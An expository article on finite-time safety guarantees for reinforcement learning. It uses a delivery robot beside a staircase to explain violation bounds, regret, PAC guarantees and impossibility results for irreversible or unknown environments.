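# Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Dynamics and Safety Requirements

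## What a finite-time safety guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns from the consequences of its actions. It acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning adds a safety requirement, such as a limit on collisions, that the agent must meet while it pursues reward. This is difficult because the agent learns by trying actions, some of which may do harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly during training. Such training would be unacceptable even if the finished robot performed well.

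A finite-time safety guarantee is a theorem that limits this harm with an explicit number of steps, samples or violations. Guarantees with nearly the same name can rule out very different things, and some "zero violation" theorems still allow regular accidents.

### A delivery robot beside a staircase

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to a desk on the same floor. The floor is a grid of three rows of six squares. The mail room is at the west end of the south row and the desk is at the east end. The four squares between them are the open top of a staircase. At each step the robot tries to move one square north, south, east or west, and stays put if a wall is in the way. The floor is polished, so one time in a hundred the robot slides one square south instead of moving in the direction it chose.

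This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states (the squares), actions (the four moves) and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. These probabilities are called the dynamics. The probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is usually written $P(s' \mid s, a)$. It depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

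A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Two policies matter here. The edge route runs along the middle row, right beside the stairs, and takes seven moves. The robot makes four of them from squares where a slide means a fall, so it falls with probability $1 - 0.99^4$, about 3.9%. The wall route runs along the north row and takes nine moves. There the robot falls only if it slides twice in succession, which happens on about 0.04% of deliveries. (The layout is a variant of cliff walking, an exercise in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook.)

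One delivery attempt is an episode. It ends when the robot reaches the desk, falls down the stairs, or has made a fixed number of moves, and a reset then returns it to the mail room. Resets matter because a fall ends only the current episode if someone repairs the robot and carries it back upstairs. Otherwise, the robot learns nothing more after its first fall. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) points out that resets are often impossible or very costly in real deployments.

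### Two things the robot may not know

The robot may not know how the world responds to its actions, for example that it will slide on a slippery floor. Separately, it may not know what counts as unsafe. It could have a perfect model of the floor, including how it slides, and still not know that the bottom of a staircase is unsafe.

Much research leaves either the dynamics or the safety requirements unknown, but not both. Prajapat and colleagues give their agent the safety constraints and let it learn the dynamics; an earlier method that they discuss learned the constraints but needed the exact dynamics. Zuo and Stradi (2026) leave both unknown in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. They still give their agent the limit it must stay under and one policy known to be safe, and the agent observes a numerical cost at every step. In this literature, an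 "unknown" safety requirement nearly always comes with some such source of evidence about harm, because the agent could not learn the requirement without one.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes three kinds of safety requirement that researchers want met even during training: a limit on the total cost of an episode, a set of states the agent must never enter, and a limit on the cost of each step. For the robot, these might be a cap on scrapes per delivery, a ban on the stairs, and a speed limit.

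### Four promises

Suppose for now that a violation is a fall, and let $v_k$ be 1 if the robot falls on delivery $k$ and 0 otherwise. We could then make any of four different promises.

| Promise | In symbols | What the robot may still do |
|---|---|---|
| No violation at any time | $v_k = 0$ for every $k$ | Deliver slowly, or not at all, but never fall |
| A bounded number of violations | $\sum_k v_k \le B$ | Fall up to $B$ times, at any point in its life |
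| Safety from a bounded time onward | $v_k = 0$ for every $k > K_0$ | Fall on every one of the first $K_0$ deliveries |
| Total violations grow more slowly than time | $\sum_{k \le K} v_k \le C K^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha < 1$ | Go on falling for ever, at a falling average rate |

The first is what most people mean by "safe", but a robot that starts with no information cannot guarantee it. As Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, an agent that knows neither the costs nor the dynamics cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. Proofs of zero violation therefore always assume some prior knowledge. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) show that if their agent knows a strictly safe policy (one that meets the requirement with room to spare), every policy it runs is safe.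 Otherwise, it must first find such a policy. It violates the requirement during that search, but the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues.

A bound on when falls stop is stronger than a bound on how many occur. If a robot is safe after delivery $K_0$, it falls at most $K_0$ times, but a robot limited to three falls might have two in its first week and the third on delivery 900,000. The difference matters to whoever decides when to take down the barrier at the top of the stairs. A limit on the number of falls is useful where each accident is repairable and somebody has to pay for it, while a limit on time is more useful where training happens on a closed site.

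The last promise is the weakest, and its strength depends heavily on the exponent. Müller and colleagues prove a bound on total violation of order $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes. The bound on the average per episode therefore shrinks like $K^{-0.07}$, and reducing it tenfold takes roughly $2 \times 10^{14}$ times as many episodes. (Their simulations, with hand-tuned settings, did much better than the theorem guarantees.) *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) has since improved the bound on the total to one that grows at most like a power of a logarithm. But this total adds up the sizes of violations, and even a bounded total would allow infinitely many tiny violations.

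The last promise is also almost worthless if safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the total. Suppose the requirement is at most 2 expected falls per 100 deliveries, and the robot alternates between its two routes. The edge route exceeds the limit by 1.94 percentage points, and the wall route is 1.96 points below it. The total violation then stays below zero, even though every second delivery breaks the rule. Müller and colleagues found this problem both in theory and in practice, where a standard algorithm kept alternating between unsafe and over-cautious policies while its net total looked acceptable. They instead count only the positive excesses, $\sum_k \max(0, \text{excess}_k)$, since, as they remark, driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall in the previous one.

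### In expectation, with high probability, with probability one

Chance enters a guarantee in two places, and it pays to look for both.

Safety guarantees differ in what they require. Suppose the average repair bill must not exceed 10 euros per delivery. A robot that does 10 euros of damage on every delivery meets this limit, and so does one that does 1,000 euros of damage on one delivery in a hundred and none on the rest. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this kind of limit with a probabilistic one, under which the robot must stay inside the safe states for a whole episode with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small tolerated chance of failure. The two are not equivalent, though a suitably chosen cost can make the limit on the average imply the probabilistic one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations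 in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a still stricter requirement, that the cost not exceed its threshold with probability one. On the slippery floor, if the cost is a fall and the threshold is zero, no policy that ever delivers a parcel can meet this requirement, because every such policy has some chance of falling.

"Zero violation" here means that Zuo and Stradi's agent satisfies its constraints on expected cost in every episode. Under a limit of 2 expected falls per 100 deliveries, a robot could run policies exactly at the limit and fall about 20 times in 1,000 deliveries without violating its constraint.

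The guarantee as a whole is also probabilistic, because the learning process it covers is random. Suppose the bound is three falls during training. If it holds in expectation, it limits the average number of falls across many robots trained in the same way, so it would allow 97 robots that never fall and three that fall a hundred times each. If it holds with high probability, say 95%, a training run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding three falls, but a run that does exceed them could have any number. If it holds with probability one, the chance of exceeding three falls is zero.

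In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove that their agent finds every unsafe action in a finite expected time, using a yes-or-no signal of damage after each action. The agent is therefore certain to finish eventually, but not necessarily by any fixed deadline. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the search takes more than ten times its expected time is at most one in ten.

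### Per step or for the whole run

A probability of safety also needs a unit. If the robot is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through 1,000 steps unharmed with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A robot that stays safe with probability 0.999 at each step has an even chance of surviving 693 steps, and that chance approaches zero as the run gets longer. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it needs a per-step safety probability of about 0.99999. The wall route has a 0.04% chance of a fall on each delivery, which gives a one-in-three chance of at least one fall over 1,000 deliveries.

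Real steps are seldom independent. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, consider a robot that carries a payload of unknown mass. If its estimate of the mass is wrong, it is wrong at every step, so failures cluster in the same runs. In general, a 0.999 probability of safety at each of 1,000 steps is compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.999 that the whole run is safe, so the per-step guarantee alone gives no assurance about the run. Lew and colleagues instead require that all constraints hold together at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$. They build a set of possible models that contains the true one throughout the run with that probability, and plan actions that are safe under every model in the set. The constraints can then be violated only if the set fails to contain the true model, so the guarantee does not depend on the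 length of the run.

The usual alternative is to add up the failure probabilities, which doesn't require independence. Mestres and colleagues do this over successive updates of a policy. If the estimates for one update fail with probability at most $\bar\delta$, their bound on violation holds through $K$ updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$. At $\bar\delta = 0.0001$, that is 90% for 1,000 updates, but it falls to zero at 10,000, which leaves no guarantee. A smaller $\bar\delta$ restores the guarantee, and the number of trial episodes each update needs grows only with $\log(1/\bar\delta)$. By their formula, keeping the overall risk at 5% over a million updates instead of a thousand takes at most about 60% more episodes per update.

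### Regret and PAC guarantees

Most reinforcement learning theory measures reward, and safety results use its two main performance measures. $V^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in one episode, and $V^*$ is the same quantity for a reference policy, usually the best policy or, under constraints, the best safe policy.

Regret is how much less reward the agent collects while learning than the reference policy would have collected:

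$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^* - V^{\pi_k} \right).$$

If $R_K$ grows like $\sqrt{K}$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") concerns the result of learning. After a stated number of samples, the agent has a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$\Pr\left( V^* - V^{\hat\pi} \le \varepsilon \right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A common variant counts the episodes in which the agent's policy is worse than $\varepsilon$-optimal, and limits their number instead.

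Neither a regret bound nor a PAC bound limits harm. Regret counts a robot's fall only as lost reward, so a wrecked robot and an undelivered parcel may count equally. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, observe that regret does not separate a few severe mistakes from many small ones, and that an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could still give the worst treatment to infinitely many patients. A PAC bound does not limit losses during the sampling period. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stricter standard that limits the loss in every round $t$ by a function of $t$. This prevents an agent from returning to a terrible policy after many rounds. But they also prove that no such limit can shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so it excludes almost nothing in the first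 rounds.

### Why convergence is not enough

Older results often guarantee only that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the limit. Such a guarantee puts no bound on the harm done during learning, because a limit does not depend on what happens in any finite number of early episodes, even the first million.

Some convergence proofs even assume that the agent keeps taking harmful actions. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, converges with probability one if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, a condition that *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) restates. To meet this condition, the robot must repeatedly drive south onto the stairs from each of the four squares beside them. The policy that Q-learning learns also doesn't account for the agent's own random exploration. In the cliff simulations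 of *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Q-learning settled on the path along the cliff edge, which is best for an agent that never errs, and the agent fell more often when it explored more randomly. SARSA, a related method, accounts for the agent's random moves and learned to stay away from the edge.

An experiment in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows the difference between eventually learning to avoid violations and avoiding them throughout training. A standard learning algorithm accumulated violations until its policy improved and the count levelled off. The same kind of training with a filter that overrides unsafe actions produced no violations in five runs of each of two tasks. Violations during training matter whenever the intermediate policies have effects of their own. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration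 for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose developers may inspect, evaluate or deploy versions from the middle of training.

The problem is worse when the agent cannot be reset. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in any computable environment. It proves that if such an agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever, it explores so thoroughly that, with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible. One such event is the agent's own destruction. This does not count as a failure under the definition of optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs still counts as optimal, because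 no policy could do better from there.

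## A first choice with no information

An agent that starts with no information cannot guarantee that it will avoid all harm, and a model with three states proves this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the starting state, the agent has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to Heaven, where every later step gives high reward, and the other leads to Hell, where every later step gives low reward. The agent cannot leave either state, and nobody resets it.

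The delivery robot's mail room might have two identical exits, one leading to the corridor and the other to a stairwell from which nobody will retrieve the robot. The robot cannot ignore either door, because either might lead to the corridor, but it cannot safely try one.

### No algorithm beats a coin toss

Suppose the robot knows that it is in one of two buildings, which differ only in where the doors lead. In building A the left door opens onto the stairwell, and in building B the right door does. When the robot makes its first choice, it has observed exactly the same things in both buildings. Whatever its algorithm, it therefore opens the left door with the same probability $q$ in both. It falls with probability $q$ in building A and $1-q$ in building B, so in the worse building its chance of falling is

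$$\max(q,\, 1-q) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A robot that always picks the left door will certainly fall in building A. If it tosses a coin instead, it falls with probability 1/2 in either building, and no algorithm can guarantee better. More computing power would not help, and neither would a perfect damage signal, because the signal arrives after the choice.

The same argument limits reward. If each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, the expected loss over $T$ steps is at least $(T-1)/2$ in one of the two environments. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already used a pair of environments with swapped actions to show that every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of them.

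The risk of falling can be higher when there are more actions. Suppose there are $k$ doors and only one is good. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the robot opens door $i$ first. These probabilities add up to 1, so there is a door $i$ with $p_i \le 1/k$. In the building where that door is the good one, the robot falls with probability at least $1 - 1/k$, which is 90% for ten doors.

The bound depends on how common the harmful actions are. If $m$ of the $k$ doors are harmful, whichever door the robot picks is harmful in a fraction $m/k$ of all possible arrangements, so some arrangement gives it at least that chance of falling. With one bad door in a hundred, the bound is only 1%. But the risk accumulates over several such choices. A robot that must pass through ten rooms, each with one good door and one bad, survives with probability at most $2^{-10}$ (less than 0.1%) in the worst building.

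Without resets, the robot gets only one attempt. If someone carries it back to the mail room after each fall, it can try the doors in turn. It then loses at most $k-1$ episodes before it finds the good one, so the number of violations is bounded. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) proves that it cannot do much better. In an environment where every wrong first action forfeits the rest of the episode, any algorithm that runs for at least $k$ episodes loses at least $k/4$ episodes in expectation in the worst case.

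### Waiting is safe and useless

If the robot has a harmless third action, waiting in the mail room, safety becomes trivial. The robot can avoid falling by waiting forever, but then it never delivers anything.

Waiting reveals nothing about the doors, so the robot's observations are the same in both buildings until it opens a door. Let $p_L$ be the probability that it opens the left door first, and $p_R$ the probability that it opens the right door first.

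| | Reaches the corridor | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Building A (stairwell on the left) | $p_R$ | $p_L$ |
| Building B (stairwell on the right) | $p_L$ | $p_R$ |

The robot's chance of success in each building equals its chance of falling in the other. If it must keep the risk of a fall below 1% in both buildings, it reaches the corridor less than 1% of the time in either. A useful theorem therefore has to guarantee both safety and performance, which is impossible for this robot without further information.

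*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a similar result for an agent with a single risky action. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The agent knows the policy works on one familiar input, and that the policy's reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. Suppose every input is at distance $T$ from the familiar one. Committing might then earn 1 every time, or it might earn $1 - LT$.

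With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, an agent that never commits misses 1,000 units of reward in the good case, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the bad case. The agent cannot tell the cases apart before it commits, so its expected regret in one of them is at least 499.5. That is about half a unit per round, and a longer run does not reduce this average.

Liaw and Plaut get a positive result when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Their agent commits only on inputs close enough to the familiar one that a mistake would be tolerable, and its average regret goes to zero. But the agent still needs a way to abstain that is known to be harmless, and a helicopter in mid-air has none.

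### Assuming that mistakes are recoverable

Plaut and colleagues group the ways around the problem into three types: assume the agent can recover from any error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for outside help. Most of the theory relies on the first approach.

Resets are one form of recoverability. Another is to assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) explain that regret theory needs something like this because the agent in a general MDP may enter a state from which it cannot reach the best rewards. They relax the assumption slightly to allow extra states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still calls the communicating assumption "fairly standard".

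Even when the assumption holds, a regret bound can guarantee nothing for a long time. The diameter $D$ of an MDP is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. Bartlett and Tewari cite an earlier regret bound of order $D S \sqrt{AT}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, up to logarithms. Suppose Hell had an exit that took 1,000 steps to reach. With three states and two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound would guarantee nothing for the first 18 million steps because it would exceed $T$. With no exit, $D$ is infinite and the bound never applies. Bartlett and Tewari improve the bound by replacing $D$ with a smaller quantity, but they also prove that some dependence on how long it takes to reach the best states is unavoidable.

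### How a ruined agent can have low regret

A less obvious way to assume recoverability is to build it into the definition of regret. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, He, Zhou and Gu (2020) define regret as the sum over all steps $t$ of $V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$, the gap between the best policy's value and the agent's. Both values count only future reward from $s_t$, the state the agent has actually reached.

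Suppose an agent is certain to choose Hell. The first step gives no reward, and each later step gives 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99. At the first step, the best policy is worth $0.99/(1-0.99) = 99$ and the agent's policy is worth 0, so its regret is 99. From the second step on, the agent is in Hell, where even the best policy gets no reward, so its regret at each step is 0. After a million steps its total regret is still 99, an average of about 0.0001 per step, so by this measure it has learned almost perfectly.

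This is how He and colleagues can prove that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$ in every finite MDP, without resets and without assuming that the MDP is communicating. They note that an agent may get stuck in bad states after its first few steps, so their guarantee does not ensure that it learns a good policy. The asymptotic optimality that Cohen and colleagues study has the same limitation. Researchers still use this definition of regret. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) measures regret along the agent's own trajectory in the same way, with a different scale.

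Kosoy describes a version of regret for learning in episodes without a true reset. It compares the agent with a policy that makes the same choices in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one, so any trap the agent has already entered counts as given. According to Kosoy, algorithms designed to keep this regret low across a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

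Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by running the agent and a reference policy separately from the same starting state and comparing their total rewards. If the reference policy goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, which after a million steps is 999,999 instead of 99.

### Outside help and prior knowledge

If mistakes are permanent, an agent has to learn about them without making them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly. Their agent can instead ask a mentor, who shows which action to take.

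An agent with prior knowledge of exactly which actions cause harm has nothing left to learn about safety. Some methods need only regular resets and one policy known to be safe. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the agent a graph of which states each action can lead to, without the probabilities. The graph shows which moves the agent can never undo, but not whether it would want to undo them.

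Kosoy argues that the assumption of prior knowledge is weaker than it looks, because for any task a person can do, somebody already has the knowledge. The difficulty is transferring it to the algorithm, since much of it is intuitive and hard to write down.

### Exploring only where the agent can return

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an early treatment based on prior knowledge. They observed that most exploration methods assume that any state is reachable from any other. They call this property ergodicity, a word that Bartlett and Tewari reserve for a stronger condition. They also observed that most physical systems would break before such methods had learned much. They therefore require the agent to preserve its ability to return to its starting state, rather than assuming that the whole environment is ergodic in their sense.

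Their agent starts with a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over possible dynamics $P$. It explores until a recall at a random time $T$, which finds it in some state $S_T$, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\left[ \Pr\left(\text{the agent gets home from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_r \mid P\right) \right] \ge \delta.$$

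Here $\delta$ is the required chance of success, so a higher value is safer.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why some simpler definitions of safety fail. A way home may exist under every possible dynamics without the agent knowing which way it is. For example, a robot in a room with two exits, one of which leads home, has a way back in either case but must guess which exit to take. Averaging the possible dynamics also fails. Suppose a door behind the robot is either always unlocked or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying always gets through eventually. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. Listing the safe states and actions fails too, because a single action may belong to both a safe policy and an unsafe one.

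Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows one. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into the problem of getting an agent home. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three terms to be true. The agent must pass through one state for each clause, and it can move on only if the term for that state is true. It does not know the assignment, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

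The proof shows slightly less than the theorem states. It shows that checking a given exploration policy is hard, using one policy that leaves home and waits at the far end. An agent in this environment could avoid all risk by always staying at home.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this problem by using a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They plan with the average dynamics but subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition, large enough that the result never overstates the true chance of return. The agent first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the condition. This makes the method overly cautious. In one grid example, its estimate of the risk of getting stuck was twice the true risk of 20%.

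They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for a 2 km by 1 km area. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. An explorer with no safety condition soon got stuck in one. Compared with that explorer, the rover learned more than twice as much about the terrain at $\delta = 0.98$ and about eleven times as much at $\delta = 0.70$, as measured by the reduction in its uncertainty. The safety condition helped exploration here because a stuck rover learns nothing more. But the rover made a new plan after every step, and $\delta$ applies to each plan, so 0.98 is not its probability of surviving all 15,000 steps.

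The rover also had a height map made from orbit and could measure the slopes ahead before it committed itself. A robot facing two identical doors has no such evidence. If it believes each door has an even chance of being safe, any plan that is sure to open one before the recall has at best an even chance of a safe return.

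## Certifying that a policy is safe for ever

A robot that can be reset after a fall can learn which actions lead to falls by trying them. Suppose it also trains in a simulator, where falls do no damage and it can restart at any time. It knows from the start which states are unsafe, so only the dynamics are unknown. After a stated number of samples, it must have a policy whose chance of staying safe for ever is close to the best possible.

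In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for the whole class of requirements of the form "never leave the safe states". The number of samples in such a guarantee may depend on the number of states and actions, the requirement, and the accuracy and confidence wanted, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

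### Two parking bays

The proof needs only three states. Suppose the delivery robot has finished its work and must park for good. It starts in bay A, where at each step it can stay or roll into bay B, which it can leave only by accident. One of the bays has a slight slope, and at each step the robot spends there, it rolls out onto the stairs with a small probability $p$. The sloping bay is B in building 1 and A in building 2.

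In building 1 the best policy is to stay in bay A, and in building 2 it is to move to bay B at once. Each policy is safe for ever in the building where it is best. In the other building, the robot survives $t$ steps on the slope with probability $(1-p)^t$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows, so it is certain to fall eventually.

No policy can do well in both buildings. Let $\varepsilon$, the tolerated shortfall from the best possible chance of safety, be less than 1/2. A policy that is good enough for building 1 must stay in bay A for ever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because every visit to bay B ends in a fall. In building 2, the same policy falls from bay A with probability at least

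$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} p(1-p)^{t-1}(1-\varepsilon) = 1-\varepsilon,$$

which leaves it at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of safety where certainty was available.

The rest of the proof shows that the agent cannot tell the buildings apart in time. Alur and colleagues let the algorithm output a policy after every sample. If the algorithm is PAC, then with probability at least 90% it outputs at most $N$ bad policies in total. We set $K = 2N+1$ and choose $p$ small enough that $(1-p)^K \ge 0.9$. We then run the algorithm in a third building where both bays are level.

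Every policy is bad for at least one of the two sloping buildings, so among the first $K$ policies, more than $N$ are bad for building 1 or more than $N$ are bad for building 2. The algorithm's guarantee therefore cannot hold for both buildings on the same sequence of policies. In building 1, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.9, and no slide occurs in $K$ samples with probability at least 0.9, so both happen with probability at least 0.8. A run without a slide looks exactly like a run in the level building. In the level building, the algorithm must therefore produce policies that satisfy the guarantee for building 1 with probability at least 0.8, and by the same argument the same holds for building 2. These two events are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1, which contradicts the total of at least 1.6.

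If an algorithm guarantees at most $N = 1{,}000$ bad policies, then $K = 2{,}001$, and any slope with $p$ below about 0.00005 breaks the guarantee. If $N$ is a million, a slope with $p$ of about one in 19 million breaks it. Even at $p = 0.00005$, a robot in the wrong bay that takes one step per second falls after about five and a half hours on average.

### Small errors and infinite time

The theorem depends on a property that Alur and colleagues call non-robustness. An arbitrarily small change in one probability can turn a policy that is safe for ever into one that is certain to fail. The change has little effect over short periods, as the chance of a fall from each kind of bay shows.

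| Time parked | Level bay | Sloping bay, $p$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 million steps | 0 | 63% |
| 10 million steps | 0 | 99.995% |
| For ever | 0 | 100% |

This problem directly affects an agent that plans with a learned model. Alur and colleagues adapt an example from Littman and colleagues (2017) in which two of the model's probabilities are very slightly wrong. The best policy according to the model is then certain to violate the requirement in the real environment. Shrinking the error doesn't help unless it reaches exactly zero.

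Discounted reward, which counts later rewards for less, does not have this problem, and algorithms with PAC guarantees for it exist. However, Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward chosen without knowing the transition probabilities can replace "never fall" and always lead to the safest policy. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step until it falls, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. A policy that falls at the first step with probability 1%, and is otherwise safe for ever, is worth about 99. A policy that falls with probability one in 100,000 at every step is worth about 99.9. The second policy scores higher, although it is certain to fall eventually and the first has a 99% chance of never falling.

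Long-run average reward would rank these two policies correctly, and it can express "never fall" exactly. Because it can, the same impossibility applies to it, and no PAC algorithm exists for average reward in general.

### Which requirements can be learned

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on a system's entire run, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". It can express "never on the stairs", "eventually at the desk" and "off the stairs for the next two steps".

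Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL requirement is PAC-learnable exactly when there is a fixed finite horizon $H$ such that the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the requirement. "Off the stairs for the first 100 steps" meets this condition. "Never on the stairs" and "eventually at the desk" do not, because after any finite number of steps, a robot that has stayed off the stairs could still step onto them, and a robot that has not reached the desk could still reach it.

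Alur and colleagues prove their result with one example of an unlearnable safety requirement. The result of Yang and colleagues is stronger because they construct a pair of environments for every requirement that lacks a finite horizon. Their theorem also holds for an agent that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

They also derive how many samples $N$ an algorithm needs in such a pair. If $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure and $p$ is the probability of the rare transition that tells the environments apart, then

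$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

Until the rare transition appears, the agent can do no better than a coin toss. At $\delta = 5\%$, it needs at least 2,302 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Because this minimum keeps growing as $p$ shrinks, no finite number of samples is enough for every $p$.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms in a small environment of this kind, varying $p$ from 0.1 to 0.001. For every $p$, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose towards 1 with more samples, but small values of $p$ required many more. Since users don't know $p$, they can't tell whether 10,000 samples are enough.

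*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), a later paper by the same team, gives a general condition under which learning is possible. For every tolerance, there must be a horizon after which nothing can change a run's score by more than that tolerance. Discounted reward meets this condition. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after the first 460 steps is worth less than 1% of the maximum total. "Never fall" doesn't meet it, because two runs can be identical for a billion steps and still score 1 and 0 if one robot then falls.

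### Checking a policy that already exists

Even if an engineer supplies a finished policy and asks only for a proof that it works, the problem is no easier. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study how to certify that a given policy reaches a target with probability one. If the dynamics are known, this can be proved with a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a non-negative number that, outside the target, falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step. Since the number cannot fall below zero, the agent reaches the target with probability one.

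Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further information about the environment, no algorithm can learn such a certificate, or check one that someone else proposes, from a number of samples fixed in advance. If a door on the robot's route opens on one attempt in a million, a robot that keeps trying will eventually get through, so a valid certificate exists. But until someone sees the door open, the records are the same as those for a permanently locked door, for which there is no certificate. It takes about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it open. Samples can miss this rare event, which makes the policy succeed, just as they can miss the one in the parking bay that makes the policy fail.

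### What a clean record proves

The simplest way to avoid this problem is to require safety over a fixed number of steps instead of for ever. Even an agent that knows nothing about the dynamics can then obtain a guarantee by counting.

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent episodes under a fixed policy without a violation. If its true chance of a violation per episode were $x$, it would have had such a clean record with probability $(1-x)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

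$$x = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$. So $n$ clean episodes show, with 95% confidence, that the violation probability is at most about $3/n$. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use the general form of this rule for any confidence level, and a version that allows for some violations. After 300 clean deliveries, the limit is about 1%. With one fall in 300, it is about 1.6%.

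The rule requires many deliveries when the limit is low. Showing that the robot falls on at most 0.1% of deliveries takes 3,000 deliveries without a fall. The wall route has a 0.04% chance of a fall, so it would pass that test about 30% of the time.

The evidence also applies directly to only one policy, and an agent's policy changes as it learns. Cloete and colleagues prove that if the new policy never chooses any action with more than $\alpha$ times the old probability (or probability density, for continuous actions), its chance of a violation over an episode of $T$ steps is at most $\alpha^T$ times the old bound. For $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 1.01$, the bound grows 2.7 times. For $\alpha = 1.1$, it grows almost 14,000 times, so even a very good record guarantees nothing. They acknowledge this and recommend the bound for short episodes.

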